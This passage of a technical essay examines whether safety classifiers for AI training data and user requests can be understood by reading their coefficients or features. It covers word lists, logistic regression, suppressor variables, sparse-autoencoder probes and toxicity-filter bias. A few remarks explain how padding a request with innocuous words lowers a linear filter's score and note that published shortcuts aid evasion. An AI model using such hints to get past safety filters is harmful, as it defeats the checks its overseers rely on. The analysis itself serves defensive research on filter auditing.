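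*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also aimed for high recall, but with a much broader definition of harm that included hate speech, violence and bad advice. GPT-4o-mini scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers measured how well cheaper classifiers reproduced those scores. One type was a retrained text-embedding network. Another was Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model, given the scoring instructions. The final filter ran one of each and used the higher score.

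| Classifier | Recall, pages scored 1 or more | Recall, pages scored 3 or more | F1 across all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity list | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Embedding network, base size | 77.5% | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| Embedding network, large size | 88.5% | 65.6% | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% | 0.35 |
| Base embedding network and Qwen combined | 95.4% | 74.8% | 0.36 |

The combination had the highest recall for pages with any degree of harm, and Maini and colleagues call it the stronger filter on that measure. Part of this is automatic, because taking the higher score flags everything that either classifier flags, so recall cannot fall, but false alarms accumulate. The combination had a lower F1 than either embedding network in the table. Its two classifiers also tended to miss the same pages. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed about 2.4% of the unsafe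 pages, but it missed 4.6%.

The profanity list caught 3% of unsafe pages, while O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98% of its targets. The lists differ in quality, since one is a generic list of rude words and the other came from thousands of labelled papers. The harms also differ. Virology has a vocabulary that rarely appears elsewhere, but people can give dangerous advice or insult a group in ordinary words. Expressive classifiers probably gain most on harms that can be expressed in ordinary words.

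Unfortunately, those are also the harms that removing text does least to prevent, and a more accurate classifier can't change that. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same kind of scored data. Before any later safety training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests under ordinary sampling. Models also trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger did so less often. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering prevents behaviour that needs precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, but does little about behaviour that needs only a certain style of response.

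### Reading the decisions instead of the coefficients

Developers may not need coefficients to check a filter for training data. Unlike the requests users might send, a training set is finite and already available to them, so they can store, count and read every decision the filter makes on it.

The simplest way to check a filter is to read a random sample of the documents it removed. O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve documents removed by their two-stage filter, two from each source. They include a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. A reader can see, without understanding how ModernBERT works, that it treated mentions of a pandemic as knowledge of how to cause one. A random sample of 400 removed documents would be enough to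 estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points.

A developer can also compute, for each word, the share of documents containing it that the filter removed:

removal rate of a word = removed documents containing it / all documents containing it

This produces a list much like a list of coefficients, and it works for any classifier. If documents mentioning "sarin" had a strangely low removal rate, the developer would see it whether the filter was linear or not.

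A linear filter's coefficients can separate a word's own effect from that of nearby words, which a removal rate cannot do. For example, "lockdown" might have a high removal rate only because it tends to occur near "coronaviruses". The coefficients show which of the two words the score depends on.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared two word lists, a fastText classifier and a neural network on web sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. One list, which contains sexual vocabulary, flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other, a list of slurs, flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. The researchers could explain the second result by reading the list, which contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

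Coefficients and removal rates can't show whether a removal was right, so someone also has to judge that. Two students read 500 of the sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so this is not the filters' overall error rate. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

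### What samples miss

As with live requests, random samples reveal false positives much more easily than misses. After blocklist filtering, the main training set in *Deep Ignorance* still had about 375 million documents. If one in 100,000 were dangerous, the model would train on 3,750 dangerous documents, and a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 random documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues reviewed flagged text by hand and found that it matched what they meant to remove, but that review could not show what the classifier missed.

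A few thousand documents may affect models more as the models improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the open question of whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example.

Developers can find harmful text that a filter missed more efficiently by using a different classifier to choose what people review. Stranisci and colleagues ran three language-model filters on 257,210 sentences that all four training-data filters had passed, and each flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Many of these flags concerned privacy or copyright, which the original filters were not designed to detect, and the new filters also make many mistakes. But a reviewer would find missed harms much faster in a few thousand flagged sentences than in a random selection. A linear filter usually misses a harmful document because the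 document's words have small coefficients or none, so inspecting the coefficients helps less here.

Word lists can expose a large gap in coverage. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT only on English text, and a reviewer who reads only English could miss that limitation no matter how many samples they checked. The reviewer could quickly see that a word list had no entries in French or Chinese.

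Neither method detects harm that no single document contains. A model might combine harmless facts from many sources into a dangerous ability, even if a reviewer would approve each document and an accurate classifier would give it a low score. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their filter targets medical knowledge, but that some text may build medical ability without containing any. Testing the trained model is the only way to find out whether it has gained such an ability.

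People outside the company usually have neither the samples nor the filter. O'Brien and colleagues released their data, code and models, but they noted in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. Some recent reports still give little detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists categories such as sexual content and personal data and says automated filtering removed or redacted them, but it doesn't describe the classifiers or give their error rates. Outsiders would learn more from a published word list, or from a few hundred randomly chosen decisions by a neural network.

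## Whether a linear classifier's coefficients can be understood

A published word list is useful only to people who can understand it. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is simple because every listed term counts the same. A trained linear filter may have tens of thousands of coefficients, each set by an optimization procedure. People who think the trade-off between accuracy and readability is misdescribed often begin by doubting that such a large linear classifier is readable.

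The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that people use "interpretable" for several different properties, so a claim that one model is more interpretable than another means little until someone says which property they mean. He made this argument in a KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, and developed it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

### Three kinds of transparency

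Lipton distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, coefficient and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training method, for example because they can prove that it will settle on a single best solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

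The filter that scored "write undetectable ransomware today" meets all three criteria. Anyone can add −2.5, 0.4, 1.7, 2.3 and −0.1 and see that the total is above zero. Each coefficient corresponds to a word, and mathematicians understand how logistic regression finds its coefficients.

If a filter has 100,000 word features, reading its coefficients at one per second would take about 28 hours, and the reader would have forgotten most of them by the end. A single decision is still manageable because only the words in the request contribute to it, so a request with 100 different words takes 100 look-ups and a long addition. (Lipton notes something similar about decision trees, which can be huge even though each case follows a short path through them.) A person can therefore check why the filter blocked one request without understanding what it blocks overall.

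Someone who reads only the largest coefficients may miss what decides the outcome. Suppose a long document contains 400 different ordinary words with coefficients of 0.01 each. Together they add 4.0 to the score, more than "ransomware" adds, but a summary of the ten largest coefficients would omit them all. In a KDnuggets post, Lipton raises this problem for models with a million features, and also warns that a large coefficient may belong to a feature that has the same value in 95% of cases and so explains few decisions.

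Engineers often process the word features too, which makes the coefficients harder to compare. A common method, TF-IDF, gives each word the value

x = (occurrences in this text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. Each occurrence of a word found in one text in 1,000 counts as 6.9, while each occurrence of a word found in half of all texts counts as 0.69. Two words with equal coefficients can therefore differ tenfold in their effect on the score.

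A linear probe on activations is even harder to understand. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 188,416 coefficients, all of which contribute at every token. At one arithmetic operation per second, a person would need more than four days to score a single token, and none of the numbers in the calculation would correspond to a named feature.

| | A few word features | 100,000 word features | 188,416 activations |
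|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person run it? | Yes | One short text at a time | No |
| Does each part have a meaning? | Yes | Mostly, if the features are plain words | No |
| Do people understand the training method? | Yes | Yes | For the probe, but not for the network that supplies the activations |

Lipton concludes that linear models have a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency. This is probably the least useful kind of transparency for someone who wants to know what a filter will block, and Lipton accepts in an earlier post that people outside machine learning rarely mean algorithmic transparency when they ask for interpretability.

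A classifier's size can matter more than its type of formula for whether people can understand it. The small neural network that solved the enable/disable problem has only two intermediate numbers, so a person can compute its output in their head, which nobody can do for a linear classifier with 100,000 coefficients. The networks that developers deploy are far larger than either, so this example gives little reason to think people can understand them.

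### How much the labels contribute

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, goes further than Lipton. It argues that simple models look readable mainly because their variables have familiar names. The mathematics doesn't use those names, so if an engineer renamed "ransomware" to "feature 7", every score would stay the same, but the table of contributions would no longer mean anything to a reader.

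The label of a word feature is correct by construction. For example, the program sets the "ransomware" feature to 1 exactly when that word occurs in the text. A reader therefore knows precisely what the feature measures, though not whether the text is a request for ransomware or a news report about it. The labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are not guaranteed to be correct in this way.

A commenter on the post objected that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, but agreed that the difference stops mattering between a trillion and a quadrillion. Real filters fall between these cases, so a linear filter's advantage depends on how many coefficients it has and where their labels come from.

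### Coefficients and probabilities

Even a filter with two well-named features can mislead people, because its coefficients do not act directly on the probability of harm. Rearranging the sigmoid function gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Raising a feature by one unit adds its coefficient w to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by eʷ. A coefficient of ln 5, about 1.61, multiplies the odds by five, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

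| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 45 | 0.978 | 0.078 |

The rows for 0.10 and 0.25 come from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at JP Morgan. Two people receive the same coefficient as an explanation and make the same change. If 0.5 is the cut-off for "high-risk", only one of them crosses it.

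The researchers propose replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

p ≈ ½ + score / 5.2

The number 5.2 gives the closest fit to the sigmoid. In this linearised model, a coefficient of 1.61 adds 0.31 to anyone's risk, up to the limit of 1.

To compare the two kinds of model, they invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank to take a survey, and analysed the answers of 36. Each scenario showed the coefficients of a logistic regression with two features and those of its linearised version, along with an input and both models' outputs. Participants then saw a change to one feature and had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They could also answer "don't know". They practised on three scenarios before answering six.

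Participants' success rate in judging the size of the change was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the linearised model than with the logistic model (95% confidence interval). Their most common answer about size for the logistic model was "don't know". The difference was only 3 to 16 points for the direction of the change, since a positive coefficient means that the output rises with the feature in both models. Only one participant found the logistic models easiest to use, although most said that neither kind was easiest.

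The researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, so nobody knew to apply the sigmoid. The study is good evidence that coefficients alone don't convey the size of an effect, even to professionals, but it doesn't show that an engineer who knows the formula would misjudge that size.

This problem is fairly minor for a filter. The score is a sum and the verdict depends only on whether it passes a threshold, so people can work out how deleting a word would change the verdict without calculating a probability. "Write undetectable ransomware today" scored 1.8, and the filter blocks anything above 0. Deleting "undetectable" would subtract 1.7 and leave the request blocked, while deleting "ransomware" would subtract 2.3 and let it through.

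The linearised model would also suit many filters poorly, because it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On data about loans and bankruptcies, Dervovic and colleagues estimated that this lowered AUC by at most 0.003. But a filter for a rare harm may need a threshold well above 93% to avoid flagging thousands of harmless texts, and the linearised model would give texts just below and just above that threshold the same score of 1.

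### When a coefficient corrects for another feature

Correlations between features cause a worse problem, because they can make a coefficient's sign misleading as well as its size. Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and treated large coefficients as evidence that a brain area was involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this inference can be wrong.

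In their simplest example, one sensor records the brain signal of interest, s, mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, d. A second sensor records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, since x₁ − x₂ = s, so its coefficients are (1, −1). The second sensor's coefficient is as large in magnitude as the first's, although its reading contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such coefficients to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

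Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) says that suppressors are widespread in real data and gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Age then gets a nonzero coefficient, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age.

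Something similar could happen in a safety filter. Suppose x₁ counts the names of dangerous chemicals in a text, which are more frequent in both harmful texts and technical ones. Let x₂ count ordinary laboratory words such as "pipette", which are more frequent only in technical texts. The filter does best by subtracting x₂ from x₁. An auditor who sees a negative coefficient beside "pipette" may think that harmful texts in the training data rarely mention pipettes, when they mention them as often as harmless texts do.

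The misleading coefficient can even be the larger one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages on x₁ and the same average on x₂, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best coefficient for x₂ is twice the one for x₁, even though x₂ has no information about the class. Used alone, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and x₂ has one of 0.04. Used together, they have a correlation of 0.92.

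### Haufe's correction

Haufe and colleagues also give a way to recover which features carry the signal. A linear classifier computes an estimate of the signal from the features, ŝ = w·x. They reverse this and ask how strongly ŝ appears in each feature, which means finding the list a in

x = a·ŝ + ε

Here ε is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with ŝ, and every quantity is measured from its average. Multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the data. The term with ε disappears, which leaves

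average of (x·ŝ) = a × average of ŝ²

Because ŝ is itself a weighted sum of the features, the left side equals Σw, where Σ is the table of the features' variances and covariances. The average of ŝ² is the variance of ŝ. So

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Now apply this to the two sensors. Let the signal have variance S and the heartbeat variance D, and suppose they are independent. Then x₁ has variance S + D, x₂ has variance D, and their covariance is D. With w = (1, −1):

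- first entry of Σw: (S + D)·1 + D·(−1) = S
- second entry of Σw: D·1 + D·(−1) = 0

The variance of ŝ is S, so a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call this list the pattern, and it correctly shows that only the first sensor contains the signal. The same formula turns the coefficients (1, 2) of their second example into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

The pattern is easy to approximate for a safety filter. Haufe and colleagues show that the covariance between each feature and the label can be used in its place. When the label is either "harmful" or "harmless", this covariance is proportional to the difference between the feature's averages in the two groups, so a developer can compute it for every word by counting.

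But the pattern describes the training data rather than how the filter scores a request, which depends on the coefficients. If an attacker pads a request for a dangerous chemical with irrelevant laboratory words, x₂ rises, x₁ stays the same and the score falls because x₂ has a coefficient of −1. A reviewer who saw only the pattern (1, 0) would miss this weakness. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between the information a model's activations contain and the information the model uses.

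The two lists are more informative together than either is alone. In the invented example of a filter that rated requests mentioning sarin as safer, the word has a negative coefficient and is also rarer in texts labelled harmful, so the problem is in the labels. If the coefficient were negative but the word were equally common in both groups, the filter would probably be correcting for some other word.

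### Many lists that fit equally well

Correlation can also leave the coefficients undecided. Suppose "ammonium" and "nitrate" always occur together in the training texts, so that both features equal the same number x. Their joint contribution is

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

If two words always appear together in the training texts, any two coefficients for them that add up to 3 give the same scores on those texts, whether 1.5 and 1.5, 3 and 0, or 5 and −2. Developers usually add a penalty on large coefficients to the training error. One common penalty would give each word 1.5, while another, which tends to set coefficients to zero, might keep one word and drop the other. An auditor who found no coefficient for "nitrate" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the data. The choice of penalty also affects users, because the resulting filters will give different scores to a text that contains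 only one of the words.

When a probe has 188,416 coefficients and a few thousand training examples, infinitely many lists of coefficients give exactly the same scores on those examples. Lipton's point that training finds a unique solution still holds if the developer uses a suitable penalty, but then the penalty rather than the data determines which of these lists training finds.

Adding or removing features can also reverse a coefficient's sign. In Lipton's example, vaccination might have a positive or negative coefficient in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in these groups may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu.

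A shorter list of coefficients is easier to read but does not remove these difficulties. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that a linear model with few non-zero coefficients may still need a suppressor to reach its best accuracy.

Explanations of expressive classifiers have the same weakness, so it is not a reason to prefer them. Haufe and colleagues say that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret in this respect, and according to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the problem extends to common methods of explaining them. One popular method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation, so it has all the difficulties of linear coefficients. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence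 of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that another method, which scrambles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model does, can also assign importance to a suppressor.

### Coefficients on activations

When a linear classifier uses words as features, a reader at least knows what each coefficient multiplies. Many linear probes instead take as input the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The individual coordinates of this sum need not correspond to any concept a person would recognize.

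The individual coefficients can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a probe reads two activations, (2, 1), with coefficients (5, 0). The score is 5·2 + 0·1 = 10, and only the first activation contributes to it. If the axes are turned by about 53 degrees, the same point has activations (2, −1), the coefficients become (3, −4), and the score is 3·2 + (−4)·(−1) = 10. The two probes give the same score to every text, but the coefficient with the larger magnitude is now the second one. Only the direction given by all the coefficients together has a meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

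In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a model's neurons are any easier to understand. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in an MLP layer. The layer applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes the neurons define would change what the network computes. This gives some reason to expect single neurons to have meanings, but for years most researchers thought otherwise. In InceptionV1, an early image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same one. This is one reason researchers trained SAEs to separate the concepts.

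In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped propose that explanation, rejected it for InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model anyone can download, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

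Other studies support parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reported that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

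Critics mostly question what counts as one job for a neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but said it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The same article reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL, after an earlier project had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7% figure is not directly comparable to the 90% reported for Qwen.

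One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows why the definition matters for filters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns John the Evangelist. The neuron has one simple effect on the output, but a cybersecurity filter has to tell these two subjects apart, so a coefficient on this neuron would be hard to interpret even with an accurate label.

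If most neurons do turn out to be understandable, that will not by itself make existing probes readable, because the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. It might help indirectly. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains, each neuron adds its activation, a, times one fixed list of numbers, u, to the residual stream. The score of a linear probe that reads the stream directly can therefore be split up:

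score = b + a₁(w·u₁) + a₂(w·u₂) + … + (contributions from the rest of the model)

Each w·u is a fixed number for one neuron, and that neuron may have a description. This would give the probe a list of labelled coefficients, but the list would be very long, since even GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Many neurons are also likely to be active together, which brings back the problems of correlated features.

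A developer could instead build a filter from a few chosen neurons. Shone and Dunlap tried this and found that the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Where signs and sizes can be trusted

Defenders of linear filters can reasonably argue that nobody needs to understand every coefficient in a small filter, because the signs and the largest values are often enough. Lipton concedes in his KDnuggets post that listing the biggest contributions can give a fair picture of a model with few features, and the JP Morgan participants read directions almost as well from logistic models as from linearised ones. If the features are uncorrelated, Haufe's correction only multiplies each coefficient by its feature's variance, which cannot change a sign.

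A filter whose coefficients can be understood might combine a dozen named checks, such as whether a request names a listed toxin, whether it asks for quantities, and how often the account has broken the rules. The checks would have to measure fairly separate things on similar scales. Someone reading the coefficients could then notice one with the wrong sign, although how often this catches real faults is a separate question.

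Having few coefficients does not make a linear classifier understandable if its features are opaque. Anthropic's two-stage system adds just two scores, weighted about equally, but someone whose request it blocked would still not know what made either score high.

Even with 100,000 word features, if each feature is 0 or 1, adding a new word to a text changes the score by exactly that word's coefficient, whatever else the text contains. An engineer can use this to predict the effect of an edit or to look for words that an attacker might add. It is much riskier to infer from the coefficient that the word is a sign of harm, because the coefficient may be correcting for another word, or two words that often appear together may split the weight between them. The engineer can at least check by comparing how often harmful and harmless texts contain the word.

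Even the sign of a single coefficient in a probe on the residual stream has no useful interpretation, because a different choice of axes could reverse it. A developer who wants readable coefficients first has to convert the activations into features that people can name, such as SAE features, and then test whether the names are accurate.

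## Whether reading a classifier finds faults that testing misses

Defenders of readable filters expect that people reading a list of labelled coefficients will find faults that tests miss. The filter that rated requests mentioning sarin as safer was an invented example, but researchers have found similar faults in real classifiers, some by reading and some by testing.

### A shortcut in a bioweapons classifier

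*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2024) reports the results of reading a classifier for prompts about biological weapons. The researchers asked readers to treat these results like early experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

The researchers trained logistic regression classifiers on artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless. One classifier took SAE features as input, and another took the raw activations from the model's middle layer. They tested both on several more sets of artificial prompts and one set they called "human".

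The researchers read the first classifier by looking at the prompts on which its most important features were active. One feature had a large negative coefficient, so the classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. It was active on requests for academic publication formatting, such as a word count and italics for headings, which seemed to have nothing to do with whether a prompt was dangerous.

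The researchers then counted how often the feature was active in each set. In three of the artificial sets, it was active in 10–15% of prompts, mostly harmless ones. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, much as the pneumonia models had with asthma, but the pattern came from how the data had been made.

When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of the artificial test sets, because those sets contained the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the scores would have kept the faulty feature. This is good evidence that reading a classifier can find a fault that raises scores on the available tests, although removing the feature made no difference on the "human" set.

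Reading the raw-activation classifier was less useful. The researchers looked at the prompts that most strongly triggered the activations with the largest coefficients and found polite phrases, such as thanks in advance for help. These phrases had little influence on either classifier's verdicts, while academic formatting strongly influenced both. Inspecting the readable classifier had therefore exposed a fault in the raw-activation classifier, which was trained on the same data. This supports the compromise of inspecting one model and deploying another. Publishing a shortcut also informs people who want to evade the filter.

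### How well the readable version worked

In this study, the classifier that used named features performed about as well on most sets as the one that used raw activations, though the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on the "human" prompts. The feature classifier did better on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On those prompts, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier.

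In one case, the raw-activation classifier gave different verdicts on a question about the long-term complications of pneumonia, depending on whether it was written in ordinary English or in text-message spelling. The feature classifier correctly rated both versions as harmless.

The researchers trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the classifier on every set except the "human" one. A developer who wanted equally good features for fraud or cyberattacks might have to train another SAE for each.

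Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which sort prompts using a series of yes-or-no questions. Their trees used up to five questions per prompt and were less accurate than logistic regression. As an illustration, they showed a smaller tree with three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. Anyone could follow that tree, and the researchers suggest using decision trees where understanding matters more than performance.

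An SAE cannot rebuild a model's activations perfectly, and the part it misses is called the residual. Where classifiers trained on the SAE's features did worse than those trained on raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. But a classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on the features, and the researchers suspect that traces of every feature leak into the residual. Because the residual has no labels, a filter that uses it to gain accuracy becomes less readable.

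### Finding the same faults without named features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. The 113 classification tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP.

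With so many probes, some SAE probe was bound to come first on some task by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether a developer who picks the method that does best on validation data would get better results on test data if SAE probes were among the options.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the developer would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and, separately, changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating it. In direct comparisons under both conditions, logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than an SAE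 probe.

The translated data gave the opposite result to Anthropic's. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English, but nobody could have predicted from it that the feature would fail in another language.

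Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues used only one set of tasks, about bioweapons, which may have happened to suit SAEs. They also summarized each prompt by the highest value each feature reached in it, and did the same with raw activations, which works poorly because a single activation need not mean anything. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, when only the SAE probes used the whole text, they won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through attention.

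The same problem affects a more favourable study, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It found that SAE features beat both word counts and ordinary probes at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. But the SAE classifier used features from every token, while the ordinary probe used only the last token's activations.

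Accuracy matters less here than whether the features help people find faults, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two faults by reading them. One was in a task that involved telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers then checked how the texts ended and found that ChatGPT's tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well at the task without learning anything about how people write.

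The other fault was in a well-known set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and when it differed from a label, the label often looked wrong. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict differed from about 25% of the labels.

They then looked for both faults with ordinary logistic regression. They ran the human-or-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it scored punctuation highest. On the grammar task, the sentences where the ordinary probe disagreed with the labels were also mostly mislabelled. Because this method uses only the classifier's scores, it needs no readable coefficients and would work just as well for an MLP. It might also have found the academic formatting in Anthropic's raw-activation classifier, since Bricken and colleagues had looked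 at activations one at a time rather than the probe's overall score.

Still, the researchers first found both faults by reading the features. Once they knew about the punctuation, they could easily recognize it in the other probe's scores. They also accept that SAE features have an advantage when a classifier relies on several patterns, because an ordinary probe's highest scores tend to reveal only the strongest one.

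Automatically written feature labels can be wrong. In a task about places in Italy, one feature had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted the label would have reported a shortcut that did not exist.

### Identity words in toxicity filters

People found one of the best-known faults in a text filter by typing sentences into it. The filter was Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, that scores how toxic a comment is. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tried it in 2017. Engadget reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic and "I am a man" as among the least toxic phrases.

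According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's model had done well on the test data, and the team had checked that people had labelled the training comments accurately. Users still found the problem. A second audit then showed that the mixture of training comments was misleading, because most of those with words for race, religion or gender were toxic. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words.

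Jigsaw researchers measured the imbalance. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied neural networks trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, and if the same was true of the training data, then

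share of comments with "gay" that were toxic ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 12% for the word "white". To repair the filter, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They also wrote templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and filled them with different identity words to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic.

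| | Original filter | Repaired filter |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 |

The biased and repaired filters had practically the same score on ordinary comments, because the score was an average over thousands of comments and the fault affected only a small share of them. On the template sentences, the repair reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity words by about 29%.

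Testing found this fault first, but only with a test aimed at particular words. Reading a classifier might have found it earlier. If Jigsaw had trained a logistic regression on the same comments, an engineer could have noticed a positive coefficient for "gay" without thinking of the word beforehand. The coefficient might have been small, though, because swear words in the same comments could have received most of the weight. The engineer could also have counted how often each word occurred in toxic comments, which requires no classifier.

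A known fault may still be hard to remove. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found less bias in a later version of Perspective, but some remained. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts from a language model, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Among texts scored above 0.5 from a model trained on data with toxic text filtered out, the share was 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives and another 34% to be unclear.

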